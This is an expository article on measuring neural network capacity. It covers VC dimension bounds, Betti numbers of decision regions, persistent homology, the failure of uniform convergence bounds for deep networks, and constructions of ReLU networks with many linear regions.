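# Topological and algebraic measures of neural network capacity, and how well they predict generalisation

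## What is a network's capacity, and how can shape measure it?

A neural network's capacity is the richness of the set of functions that the network, or its training procedure, can produce. A network with little capacity cannot represent a complicated pattern, but one with a lot can also represent many wrong patterns that fit the same examples, so statisticians consider capacity when they want a model to work on new data. Their standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970. Since about 2014, researchers have also borrowed the number of separate pieces and holes in a shape from topology, the dimension of a jagged path from fractal geometry, and the rate at which a volume shrinks from algebraic geometry. They hope some of these measures will predict how well a network does on data outside its training set.

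### ReLU networks and decision regions

In a feedforward network, each layer after the input layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives the output. Each neuron, or unit, in these layers multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the products and a constant called its bias. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, every neuron between the input and output layers then outputs max(0, z), where z is this sum, so positive sums pass through unchanged and all others become zero.

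Ergen and Grillo (2023), in *Topological Expressivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, write the whole network as a chain of functions,

F = T_{L+1} ∘ σ ∘ T_L ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ T_1,

where each T multiplies by a matrix of weights and adds the biases, and σ replaces every negative number with zero. The list of layer sizes is the architecture. The depth is the number of T's, the width is the size of the largest hidden layer (a layer between input and output), and the parameters are all the weights and biases together. Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera (2023), in *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis*, draw a network with layers of 3, 4, 2 and 1 neurons. It has depth 3 and width 4, with 12 + 8 + 2 = 22 weights and 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 biases, so 29 parameters.

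A ReLU neuron either passes a number on or blocks it, so the network's formula changes only where some neuron switches. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) works through a network with two inputs, three neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the next. Each of the first three neurons switches along a straight line, and the three lines cut the plane into seven parts. The fourth neuron switches along a line that bends wherever it meets one of the other three. This line splits six of the seven parts in two, which makes thirteen. Each of the thirteen is a linear region, a part of the input space on which the network computes a single linear formula.

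A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes. A network with one output can do this by assigning an input to one class if the output is positive and to the other if it is zero or negative. The decision region is the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to one class. For a network with two inputs, this region is an area we can draw, and if the network uses ReLU, its edges are straight segments. For colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the region is a subset of a 3,072-dimensional space. We can't draw that, so a few numbers describing its shape would be useful.

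### Fitting, generalising and the VC dimension

A classifier's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its error on unseen data is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same source. Researchers estimate this probability with the test error, the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training. The generalisation gap is the error on unseen data minus the training error. A classifier with a small gap can still be bad, since one that guesses at random has roughly the same high error on training data and unseen data.

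Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, separate three problems that the word "capacity" tends to blur. Representation concerns which functions an architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. Optimisation concerns which of those functions the training algorithm reaches, and this effective capacity may be much smaller than the architecture's nominal capacity. Generalisation concerns whether the learned function does as well on new data as on the training data. An architecture may be able to compute the right function even though training never reaches it, and training may reach a function that fits every training example but does poorly on new data.

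The VC dimension measures what a class of classifiers can represent. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, consider classifiers that divide the plane with a straight line and assign one side to each class. Three points that are not in a row can be labelled plus or minus in 2³ = 8 ways, and for each labelling some line separates the pluses from the minuses. This is impossible for any four points. If they form a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from those three. If three or more points are in a row, no line can produce labels that alternate along the row. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

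A line in the plane also has three parameters, two weights and a bias, but the VC dimension does not always equal the number of parameters. The curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension, because with a large enough α the curve oscillates fast enough to give any labels to any number of suitably placed points. For ReLU networks, the VC dimension grows roughly as the number of parameters times the number of layers, according to the bounds in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017).

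Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that if a class of classifiers has finite VC dimension, then with enough independent examples the training error is close to the error on unseen data for every classifier in the class, whatever distribution the data come from. No such guarantee exists for a class with infinite VC dimension. The bound on the gap between the two errors tightens as the VC dimension falls relative to the number of examples. When the VC dimension is too large, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it doesn't exclude the worst possible error.

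Large networks can fit their training data even when the labels are random. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can give any labels to any n points in d dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 103,072 parameters are enough. They trained a version of Inception, an image-recognition network, with about 1.65 million parameters, first on the true labels and then on a copy of the data with random labels. It fitted the training images perfectly both times. Its accuracy on the test images was 86% after training on true labels and 10%, the same as chance, after training on random ones.

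The gap was 14 percentage points in one run and 90 in the other, with the same architecture and optimiser. Any measure that depends on the architecture alone takes the same value in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference. An explanation has to include something else, such as the data or the particular function that training reached. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a small gap only when the VC dimension is low. Ten years later, Sterkenburg and colleagues still describe the good performance of networks that fit their data perfectly as a puzzle that the classical theory cannot solve.

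### Counting pieces and holes

Topology studies the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending without tearing or gluing. The simplest are the Betti numbers, which count a shape's holes of each dimension. The zeroth Betti number, β₀, is the number of separate pieces. The first, β₁, is the number of holes that a loop can go round, like the hole in a ring, and the second, β₂, is the number of enclosed cavities. A solid ball has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0). The surface of a ball has (1, 0, 1), since it encloses a cavity, and a solid doughnut has (1, 1, 0).

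Guss and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *On Characterizing the Capacity of Neural Networks using Algebraic Topology*, illustrate the idea with two datasets in the plane. In the first, the positive examples fill two disks and the negative examples lie everywhere else. The positive region has two pieces and no holes, so β₀ = 2 and β₁ = 0. In the second, the positive examples fill two disks and two rings, which gives four pieces and two holes, so β₀ = 4 and β₁ = 2. Most people would call the second dataset harder, and the Betti numbers quantify that intuition. At least in the plane, the experiments support this ranking, since a network with 12 hidden neurons learned the first dataset but not the second.

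The Betti numbers of a decision region describe a network with one setting of its weights. The largest values they can reach over all settings of the weights give a measure of the network's capacity. A network whose decision boundary is always a straight line has the lowest possible capacity in this sense, because its decision region always has one piece and no holes.

Ergen and Grillo credit Bianchini and Scarselli with first using Betti numbers for this purpose, in 2014. Bianchini and Scarselli added the numbers up, which loses information. For example, the two disks and two rings have a sum of 4 + 2 = 6, and so do six plain disks. Ergen and Grillo keep the numbers separate and call the whole list the network's topological expressivity.

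Betti numbers have one advantage over other measures of a single function's simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the length of a function's description depends on the language it is written in, so there is no fixed fact about which functions are simple. This objection does not apply to Betti numbers, because two networks with the same decision region have the same Betti numbers even if their weights are quite different. That does not imply that Betti numbers are related to the generalisation gap.

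Counting holes in the decision region also doesn't work for every network. Beshkov (2026), in *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks*, points out that a network that predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, has no decision region. When a network does have one, it may be much simpler than the data. If two classes of data form two hollow doughnuts side by side in space, the data have loops and cavities, but a flat plane can separate the classes. The decision region is then half of space, a single piece with no holes. Beshkov proposes counting the holes in the network's output instead, meaning the shape into which the network turns its input data.

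### Reading the shape of a finite sample

All of this assumes that the shape is known, but in practice we only have a sample of points. Taken literally, 5,000 points from the two disks are 5,000 separate pieces with no hole, and so are 5,000 points from the disks and rings. The shape has to be inferred from the distances between points, and we don't know beforehand what distance should count as close. Persistent homology therefore tries every scale and records the scales at which each piece or hole appears and disappears.

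Four points at the corners of a square with side 1 show how the method works. *Topological data analysis and clustering* (Panagopoulos, 2022) uses the same example. A ball grows around each point, all at the same rate, and the scale is the diameter of the balls.

1. At scale 0 there are four separate points. Four pieces are born.
2. Nothing happens until scale 1, when each ball touches its two neighbours. The four pieces become one. Three of them die, and the survivor lasts for ever.
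3. At that same moment the balls close into a ring around an empty centre, so a hole is born at scale 1.
4. The balls go on growing and cover the centre when the scale reaches the length of the diagonal, √2 or about 1.41. The hole dies.

The barcode shows this history as horizontal bars, one for each piece or hole, running from its birth to its death. For the square, the pieces have three bars from 0 to 1 and one that starts at 0 and never ends, and the hole has one bar from 1 to 1.41. The Betti numbers at a given scale are the numbers of piece bars and hole bars that a vertical line at that scale crosses. At scale 1.2, the line crosses one of each.

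Software usually takes a shortcut, the Vietoris–Rips construction, which links any two points that lie within the scale of each other and fills in a triangle as soon as its three corners are all linked. This gives the same answer for the square but a slightly different one for three points at distance 1 from each other. The balls leave a small gap in the middle from scale 1 until about 1.15, while the shortcut fills the triangle at once and finds no hole. *Algebraic Topology for Data Scientists* (2023) describes both constructions.

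With more points the counts change more gradually. *A Topology Scavenger Hunt to Introduce Topological Data Analysis* (2024) gives the counts for a cloud of 18 points at four scales:

| Scale | Pieces (β₀) | Holes (β₁) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 18 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 11 | 0 |
| 7.0 | 4 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 1 | 2 |

No single row is the true one, so the usual rule is to trust long bars and treat short ones as accidents of sampling. Panagopoulos drew 100 random points from each of two small squares some distance apart. Of the 200 bars for pieces, nearly all ended close to zero. One ended near scale 6, about the distance between the squares, and one had no end, so the barcode gives two pieces. The bars for holes were all short, which is correct because the squares have no holes. The rule helps little with only four points, because a bar of length 0.41 could come from a circle or be an accident of sampling.

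*Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim, 2020) cites a theorem of Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger about dense samples from smooth shapes. If every point of the shape lies within ε/2 of some sample point, and ε is small enough for how sharply the shape bends, then the union of the balls of radius ε around the sample points has the same Betti numbers as the shape.

The computation needed to find holes rises steeply with their dimension. Finding pieces requires only the pairs of points, but finding holes requires the triangles too. A thousand points form about half a million pairs and 166 million triangles. Zhang, Xiao and Wang (2020), in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes*, note that no known method finds holes as efficiently as pieces, which is probably one reason why several measures of trained networks track only the pieces.

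### The objects that researchers measure

Pieces, holes and dimensions can describe any shape, and researchers have applied them to quite different objects around a neural network:

- one decision region, a subset of the input space that belongs to a single trained classifier;
- the function space, the set of all functions that an architecture can compute as its weights vary, which is also what the VC dimension describes;
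- the weights of one trained network and its activations, the numbers that its neurons output for given inputs;
- the training path, the set of weight vectors that the optimiser visits, usually after the training error has become small;
- the loss surface near a solution, where the loss is the score that training tries to lower and the surface gives its value for every setting of the weights.

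## How does the VC dimension relate to counting pieces?

Betti numbers count pieces and holes. The VC dimension counts labellings, but the standard proofs that a network's VC dimension is finite also count pieces. These pieces lie in weight space, where each point is one setting of all the network's weights and biases, whereas a decision region lies in the input space.

### Labellings as pieces of weight space

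For N fixed inputs, the network's output on each input is a function of the weights. The signs of the N outputs give the labels, and a list of these signs is called a sign pattern. If the network can label the inputs in every possible way, all 2^N sign patterns must occur somewhere in weight space. A limit on the number of sign patterns is therefore also a limit on N.

Suppose for now that each output is a polynomial in the weights. A polynomial cannot change sign without passing through zero. If we remove every point of weight space where some output is zero, the remaining space splits into separate pieces, and the pattern of pluses and minuses is constant on each piece. There are therefore at most as many patterns as pieces. There may be fewer, because two pieces can share a pattern, as when x² − 1 is positive both to the left of −1 and to the right of 1, but an upper bound is enough here.

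Warren (1968), in *Lower bounds for approximation by nonlinear manifolds*, found such a limit in two steps. He first showed that if the zero sets of the polynomials cross cleanly, the number of pieces they leave is at most the total number of connected parts in the whole space, the zero sets and all their intersections. For example, three lines in a plane, no two parallel and not all through one point, give one plane, three lines and three crossing points. The total is seven, and the lines do cut the plane into seven pieces.

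The second step limits the number of connected pieces in each intersection. An intersection of zero sets is an algebraic set, the set of solutions to some polynomial equations. Milnor (1964), in *On the Betti numbers of real varieties*, and René Thom separately bounded the Betti numbers of such sets. Gabrielov and Vorobjov, in *Betti Numbers of Semialgebraic Sets Defined by Quantifier-Free Formulae*, give the bound on the sum of all the Betti numbers as d(2d − 1)^(n−1), for polynomials of degree at most d in n variables. The number of pieces is one of the Betti numbers, so it obeys the same bound. For a circle, d = 2 and n = 2, so the bound is 6, while the true sum is 2, for one piece and one hole.

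Together the two steps limit the number of sign patterns. In the form that network theorists use, m polynomials of degree at most d in n variables, with n no larger than m, have at most

2(2emd/n)^n

sign patterns, where e ≈ 2.718. For the three lines this comes to 133, far above the true seven. The bound is useful because of how it grows: m is raised to the fixed power n, while the number of conceivable patterns, 2^m, grows exponentially. With enough inputs, some labellings must be out of reach.

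### The bound for twelve hidden neurons

A ReLU network's output is a piecewise polynomial in the weights, because neurons switch on and off. We can therefore divide weight space into regions where each neuron stays either on or off for each of the N inputs, then count the output's sign patterns inside each region. A network with two inputs, one hidden layer of twelve ReLU neurons and one output has 12 × 3 = 36 parameters in the hidden layer and 13 in the output layer, for a total of 49.

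1. On a given input, each hidden neuron computes a sum that has degree 1 in the weights. Twelve neurons and N inputs give 12N such polynomials in 36 variables. By the formula above, they have at most 2(2e × 12N/36)^36 ≈ 2(1.81N)^36 sign patterns, and we can cut weight space into that many regions.
2. Inside one region, we know which neurons are on for which inputs. The output is then a sum of products of one output weight and one hidden-layer weight or bias, plus the output's own bias. It has degree 2 in the 49 parameters.
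3. The N outputs are N polynomials of degree 2 in 49 variables, so within one region they have at most 2(2e × 2N/49)^49 ≈ 2(0.222N)^49 sign patterns.
4. Multiplying the two counts gives a limit on the number of labellings over all of weight space, 4(1.81N)^36(0.222N)^49.
5. To label N inputs in every way, the network needs 2^N labellings. Taking logarithms to base 2, N can be at most 85 log₂N − 73.6. This holds for N = 735 and fails for every larger N.

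The VC dimension is therefore at most 735. On 1,000 inputs, the network can produce fewer than 2^774 of the 2^1000 labellings. The true VC dimension may be much lower than 735. Zhang and colleagues' construction uses n hidden neurons to fit any labels to n points, so it guarantees only that twelve neurons can fit any labels to twelve points.

### Deeper ReLU networks

In a deeper network, the same two steps alternate. Fixing which neurons are on in one layer makes the sums in the next layer polynomials in the weights again, with degree one higher. Warren's bound then limits how many pieces weight space must be cut into for that layer. Bartlett, Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian, in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, applied this to all L layers of a network with W parameters and obtained an upper bound of order WL log W on its VC dimension.

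The factor L arises because a first-layer weight is a variable in the polynomials of every later layer, so it is counted L times, while a last-layer weight is counted once. A network with most of its parameters near the output therefore has a smaller bound than one with most of them near the input.

They also proved that the upper bound is nearly the best possible, by constructing networks whose VC dimension is at least of order WL log(W/L). The construction stores labels in the binary digits of the weights. To label n × m points, it uses n numbers with m binary digits each, and the label of point (j, i) is the i-th digit of the j-th number. The first layer selects the j-th number, and the later layers extract its digits until they reach the i-th. With n = 100 and m = 10, the formulas in the paper give a network of 53 layers and 422 parameters that can label 1,000 points in every way. A network's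 VC dimension can therefore be well above its number of parameters, although few people would expect a trained network to store labels in this way.

The effect of depth on VC dimension depends on the activation function, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The table gives the known bounds on the largest VC dimension of networks with W parameters, L layers and U neurons.

| Activation function | Largest VC dimension |
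|---|---|
| Step function | of order W log W, whatever the depth |
| ReLU and other piecewise linear functions | between order WL log(W/L) and order WL log W |
| Piecewise polynomials | at least order WL log(W/L); at most order WL² + WL log W, and at most order WU |
| Sigmoid | at most order (WU)² |

*Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) applies the same method to transformers, the networks behind current language models. The proof uses a simplified kind of attention, the operation that determines which parts of its input a transformer draws on. Once the ranking of the attention scores and the on/off states of the ReLU neurons are fixed, the output is a polynomial in the weights, and Warren's bound applies as before. The length T of the input adds a term of order WL log T.

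### Sigmoid networks

Sigmoid neurons output σ(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Cutting weight space into pieces does not turn this function into a polynomial, so Warren's bound does not apply. In 1993, Angus Macintyre and Eduardo Sontag used mathematical logic to prove that the VC dimension of sigmoid networks is finite, but their method gave no useful numerical bound.

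Karpinski and Macintyre (1997), in *Polynomial Bounds for VC Dimension of Sigmoidal and General Pfaffian Neural Networks*, found one by keeping Warren's first step and replacing the second. Their general theorem is

VC dimension ≤ 2 log₂B + (16 + 2 log₂s)w,

where w is the number of weights, s is the number of different equations and inequalities needed to describe the network's computation, and B is the largest number of connected pieces that a clean intersection of the zero sets can have. If the functions are polynomials, Milnor's theorem supplies B.

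For sigmoids, B comes from Askold Khovanskii's theory of Pfaffian functions. A Pfaffian chain is a list of functions in which every derivative of each function is a polynomial in the variables, that function and the functions before it. A Pfaffian function is a polynomial in the variables and the members of such a chain. The sigmoid σ is Pfaffian because its derivative is σ − σ². Khovanskii proved an explicit limit on the number of pieces in the solution set of a system of equations in Pfaffian functions. The sine function is not Pfaffian on the whole line, as *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (2026) points out, though it is on any bounded interval. It fails on the whole line because sin(t) = 0 has infinitely many separate solutions. These infinitely many zeros also give the one-parameter curves sin(αx) an infinite VC dimension.

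For sigmoid networks, the leading term of the resulting bound in Karpinski and Macintyre's *Bounding VC-Dimension for Neural Networks* is mw(mw − 1), where m is the number of hidden and output neurons. For the network with twelve hidden neurons and one output, mw = 13 × 49 = 637, and the term is 405,132, compared with 735 for the ReLU version. The term comes from a factor 2^(q(q−1)/2) in Khovanskii's estimate, where q is the number of exponentials. Warren's first step intersects up to w zero sets at a time, each belonging to one input, and each input adds one exponential per neuron, so q = mw. The exponent is quadratic in q because Khovanskii's proof removes the exponentials one at a time. Karpinski and Macintyre hoped to remove them all at once and bring the term down to mw. The gap between 735 and 405,132 is therefore probably due more to the proofs than to the networks.

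### Where the VC dimension and Betti numbers part

*Elementary superexpressive activations* (2021) notes that Khovanskii's bounds were used to prove both Karpinski and Macintyre's VC bound and Bianchini and Scarselli's bound on the Betti numbers of decision regions. The VC bound fixes the inputs and treats the weights as variables, while the Betti number bound does the reverse. The two counts use the same mathematics but can give very different answers, as a few small classes of regions show.

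For regions on a line made up of at most k intervals, the VC dimension is 2k, twice the largest possible number of pieces. Any labelling of 2k points has at most k separate runs of pluses, and one interval can cover each run, so these regions can label 2k points in every way. They can't do this for 2k + 1 points, because the labelling that alternates and starts with a plus has k + 1 runs of pluses.

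In the plane, the VC dimension and the number of pieces no longer agree. A convex polygon has one piece and no holes, so its Betti numbers are the lowest that a non-empty region can have. Suppose we place any number of points on a circle and label them in any way. The polygon whose corners are the positive points contains no negative point, because the circle bulges outwards between the corners. (If only one or two points are positive, a thin polygon around them will do.) Convex polygons can therefore label arbitrarily many points in every way, so their VC dimension is infinite. If the polygons may have at most k corners, the VC dimension drops to 2k + 1, so triangles have 7. The VC dimension here depends on the number of corners, which Betti numbers don't measure.

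The opposite extreme is a class containing a single fixed region with a thousand islands. The region's β₀ is 1,000, but the class's VC dimension is zero because it can give each point only one label. Every trained network with frozen weights is a class of this kind. Adding fixed regions to the class raises its VC dimension slowly, since labelling N points in every way takes at least 2^N regions. A class of a million regions has a VC dimension of at most 19, however many islands each region has.

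The VC dimension thus depends only on how the regions in a class differ from each other on finite sets of points, not on the shape of any one region. Bending or stretching a region does not change its Betti numbers, so they do not depend on properties such as its size, position or number of corners. They also do not measure how far the region can move when the weights change. Neither the VC dimension nor the Betti numbers depend on where the data lie or which weights training will find.

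### Why VC bounds are vacuous for large networks

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, quote a bound of order (depth × width)/√N for ReLU networks trained on N examples. Their experiments used networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. With these values, and ignoring constants, the bound is 5,120/245, or about 21. A bound above 1 is vacuous, and this one would fall below 1 only with more than 26 million images.

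Large networks can fit almost any labels, so no proof can make the bound useful by showing that their VC dimension is small. Zhang and colleagues tried random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, as well as on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% accuracy on randomly labelled training images and 0.11% on the test images, where guessing gives 0.1%. Fitting took only somewhat longer than with true labels. On CIFAR-10, networks also fitted images whose pixels were random noise.

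Fitting one random labelling does not prove that a network can produce every labelling, but a random labelling is typical, so the experiment comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly. Rademacher complexity is the average, over random labels of plus and minus one, of how well the best function in a class matches them. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it must be near its maximum of 1 for such networks, which makes the corresponding bound vacuous too.

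The experiments are evidence against the idea that regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions, keeps the usable class small. With two standard regularisers, weight decay (which penalises large weights) and dropout (which switches off random neurons during training), the network still fitted 91% of the randomly labelled ImageNet images. With the true labels and no regularisation, it classified 59.8% of the test images correctly. Regularisation raised that figure, but most of the performance did not depend on it.

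Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that even the class of functions that training can reach is not simple. If it were, a network's training error would have to stay close to its error on unseen data. With random labels, the error on unseen data is high, so the training error would have to be high too. But the network can fit random labels, which brings its training error down while its error on unseen data stays high.

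### What Nagarajan and Kolter proved

The remaining possible repair is to restrict the bound to the functions that training produces from the data at hand, since training on random labels may reach functions that training on real data never reaches. Many bounds proposed after 2016 work roughly this way, often by limiting the size of the weights. They all rely on uniform convergence, the kind of guarantee that the VC bound gives, which covers every function in a class at once.

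Nagarajan and Kolter studied the tightest uniform bound that this repair allows. They took a collection of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ and kept only the classifiers that the algorithm produces from them. The bound is the largest difference between a kept classifier's error on unseen data and its error on any training set in the collection. They found cases where the classifiers are nearly perfect but this bound is nearly 1.

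Their main example is a linear classifier trained on N examples. Each input has a signal part, which determines the label, and a noise part, a random vector in D dimensions, with D much larger than N. Training starts from zero weights and takes one step per example. The arithmetic is simple because the noise vectors have squared length of about 32 and are nearly at right angles to each other. Multiply each output by the true label, so that positive means correct:

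- On a new input, the signal contributes 4 and the noise almost nothing. If D is a thousand times N, the noise varies with a standard deviation of about 1, so errors are very rare.
- On a training input, the signal contributes 4 and the noise contributes 32, because the weights contain a copy of that input's noise. The output is about 36.
- On a training input with its noise vector reversed, the output is about 4 − 32 = −28, which is wrong.

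The reversed training set is as probable as the original, since random noise has no preferred direction. Any collection of training sets with total probability at least three quarters must therefore contain some training set and its reversal. The classifier trained on that set has an error near 0 on unseen data but an error of 1 on the reversal, so any uniform bound covering both sets must be at least the difference. Their theorem is that for any small ε and large enough D, the true gap is at most ε while the tightest uniform bound is at least 1 − ε.

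For a ReLU network, Nagarajan and Kolter relied on an experiment. The two classes lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons. The test error fell as the number of training examples rose from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, which gives a training set as probable as the original. The trained network misclassified every point in this new set. Near each original training point, the decision boundary had bent just enough to misclassify the closest point of the other class. They conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is mostly simple but has tiny irregularities, which are too rare to affect the test error but enough to make a uniform bound useless.

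The theorem concerns two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training error and error on unseen data in both directions. In the counterexample, the classifier does worse on the reversed training set than on new data, which is harmless. A one-sided bound limits only how far the error on unseen data exceeds the training error. When every classifier in the class has an error of at most ε on unseen data, this excess is also at most ε, so the counterexample does not apply to one-sided bounds. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the same point. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledged the restriction but replied that existing techniques give two-sided bounds. They also showed that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated one-sidedly and concern the average error of randomly drawn networks, become nearly vacuous in their examples. They left open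 whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, get around the problem by comparing the trained classifier with a surrogate from a class that has a good uniform bound, for instance a version of the classifier with the noise removed. They then use the surrogate's error to bound the trained classifier's. This makes uniform convergence usable again, but it requires knowing what to remove. That is obvious in the linear example and much less so in a real image classifier.

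The result is also consistent with the classical theory, in which a class of classifiers is learnable for every distribution exactly when uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in this sense and still fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) overstates the result in saying that Nagarajan and Kolter proved every uniform bound over a fixed set to be vacuous in deep learning. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this only for particular constructed examples, and the claim about deep networks in general is still a conjecture. The bounds the survey covers replace the fixed set with the weights visited during training on one particular dataset, and they use fractal and topological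 measures of the training path.

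## How many pieces and holes can a network draw?

The VC dimension of an architecture limits how many labellings its classifiers can produce. The limit on the number of pieces and holes in its decision regions depends much more on depth. *On the Complexity of Neural Network Classifiers* (Bianchini and Scarselli, 2014) bounds the sum of a decision region's Betti numbers, which count its pieces and holes, for networks with smooth activation functions.

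### Why depth multiplies pieces

Bianchini and Scarselli explain the effect of depth with two functions on a square that runs from −1 to 1 in each direction. The function g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁² − x₂² is positive on one piece, the inside of a disk. The function t(x₁, x₂) = (1 − 2x₁², 1 − 2x₂²) stretches each quarter of the square over the whole square. The combined function g(t(x)) behaves on each quarter as g does on the whole square, so it is positive on four separate pieces. Applying t twice before g gives 16 pieces, and three times gives 64. If each layer of a network computes something like t, each new layer multiplies the number of pieces.

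Two neurons in each of l hidden layers are provably enough to draw 2^(l−1) + 1 pieces, with any sigmoid activation function. Twenty such layers, with 40 neurons in total, can draw 524,289 pieces.

With a single hidden layer, growth is much slower. For a network with one input and h arctangent neurons, the derivative of the output is a ratio of two polynomials, because the derivative of arctan(a) is 1/(1 + a²). The numerator has degree at most 2(h − 1), so the output has at most 2h − 2 turning points and crosses zero at most 2h − 1 times. It is therefore positive on at most h intervals.

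The table gives bounds on the sum of Betti numbers for a network with n inputs, l hidden layers and h hidden neurons in total. It omits constant factors except in the polynomial bounds.

| Activation function | One hidden layer | l hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | between (h/n)^n and (n + h)^(n+2) | at most 2^(h(2h−1)) (nl + n)^(n+2h) |
| Tanh | at least (h/n)^n; no polynomial upper bound | at most 2^(h(h−1)/2) (nl + n)^(n+h) |
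| Polynomial of degree r | at most ½(2 + r)(1 + r)^(n−1) | at most ½(2 + r^l)(1 + r^l)^(n−1) |

The large powers of 2 come from the same factor, 2^(q(q−1)/2), that inflated the VC bound for sigmoid networks, where q is 2h for the arctangent and h for tanh. But with a single layer of arctangent neurons, q is 2 however many neurons there are, because the derivative of the layer's output is a ratio of polynomials, so the factor is only 2. This doesn't work for tanh, because each neuron adds a new exponential. Bianchini and Scarselli consider the difference more technical than fundamental and connect it to an unsolved problem about how many solutions a system of polynomial equations can have.

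*On the Topology of Neural Network Superlevel Sets* (Gharesifard, 2026) gives a newer bound that holds whenever the activation function, or one of its derivatives, solves a simple quadratic differential equation. The logistic function, tanh and softplus all qualify. The bound is loose. For 32 tanh neurons its leading factor is 2^2016, compared with 2^496 in the older bound.

Bianchini and Scarselli also noted that the VC dimension of these networks grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, at any depth. They suggested that deep networks can therefore become more complex without losing much of their ability to generalise. This inference is doubtful, because VC bounds are vacuous for large networks.

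### Linear regions

A ReLU network computes a single linear formula within each of its linear regions, so the part of the decision region there, where the output is zero or less, is at most one convex piece. The decision region therefore cannot have more pieces than the network has linear regions. In the plane, the same limit applies to holes, because every hole contains the part of at least one linear region where the output is positive, and no such part lies in two holes.

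A single hidden layer of 32 neurons switches along 32 lines. The k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines and so adds at most k regions, which means the lines divide the plane into at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 529 regions. The network can therefore draw at most 529 pieces and 529 holes, whatever its weights.

For several layers, we can multiply. Neurons in later layers switch along bent lines, but inside any existing linear region these lines are straight. Eight neurons can cut each region into at most 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 parts, so four layers of eight have at most 37⁴ = 1,874,161 regions. This is an instance of a formula that Guido Montúfar published in 2017 and that *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (2025) restates. For d inputs, a layer of m neurons contributes the factor

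C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m neurons. The sum stops earlier if some layer so far has fewer than d neurons. Ergen and Grillo use a tighter version by Thiago Serra and colleagues, but it gives the same number here.

Upper bounds like these come from working out how many regions each added layer can create, as Gaines and Bi summarise. Lower bounds come from building a network that has many regions, as Montúfar and colleagues did in 2014 by folding the input space.

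Folding a single input x between 0 and 1 takes four neurons, which together compute

max(0, 4x) − max(0, 8x − 2) + max(0, 8x − 4) − max(0, 8x − 6).

This rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ¼, falls back to 0 at ½, rises to 1 at ¾ and falls to 0 again at 1. It folds the interval like a strip of paper, so that all four quarters lie on top of each other. Eight neurons can do this to both coordinates of a square, which divides it into 4 × 4 = 16 small squares and maps each one, mirrored where necessary, onto the full square. Whatever the later layers draw on the full square then appears 16 times in the original.

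### Ergen and Grillo's theorem

Guss and Salakhutdinov objected that a bound on the sum of Betti numbers gives little help in choosing an architecture, and conjectured that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth. Ergen and Grillo proved the conjecture and extended it to holes of every dimension. In their proof, all hidden layers except the last fold the input, and the last one cuts rings.

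1. The first three layers fold the unit square. Each divides both sides by four, so the square now consists of 64 × 64 = 4,096 small squares, all mapped onto the full square.
2. Write (u, v) for the position of a point after folding. Each of the eight neurons in the last hidden layer receives s = (1 − u) + v, which is the distance from the corner (1, 0) measured along the axes.
3. The output is a zigzag function of s. Between s = 0 and s = ¼ it has six bands of equal width, alternately positive and negative, and beyond ¼ it is flat. A small constant added to the output makes the flat part positive. The decision region of the zero-or-negative class then consists of the three negative bands.
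4. Now unfold the square. The corner (1, 0) corresponds to 32 × 33 = 1,056 points of the original square. At 992 of them, which lie inside the square, four small squares meet, and their quarter-bands join up into three diamond-shaped rings, one inside another. The other 64 points lie on the edge and have half-rings, which have no holes.

This gives 3 × 1,056 = 3,168 pieces and 3 × 992 = 2,976 holes. In general, let M be the number of small squares along each side. If the last hidden layer has w + 2 neurons and w is even, then in the plane

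β₀ = (M/2)(M/2 + 1)(w/2) and β₁ = (M/2)(M/2 − 1)(w/2).

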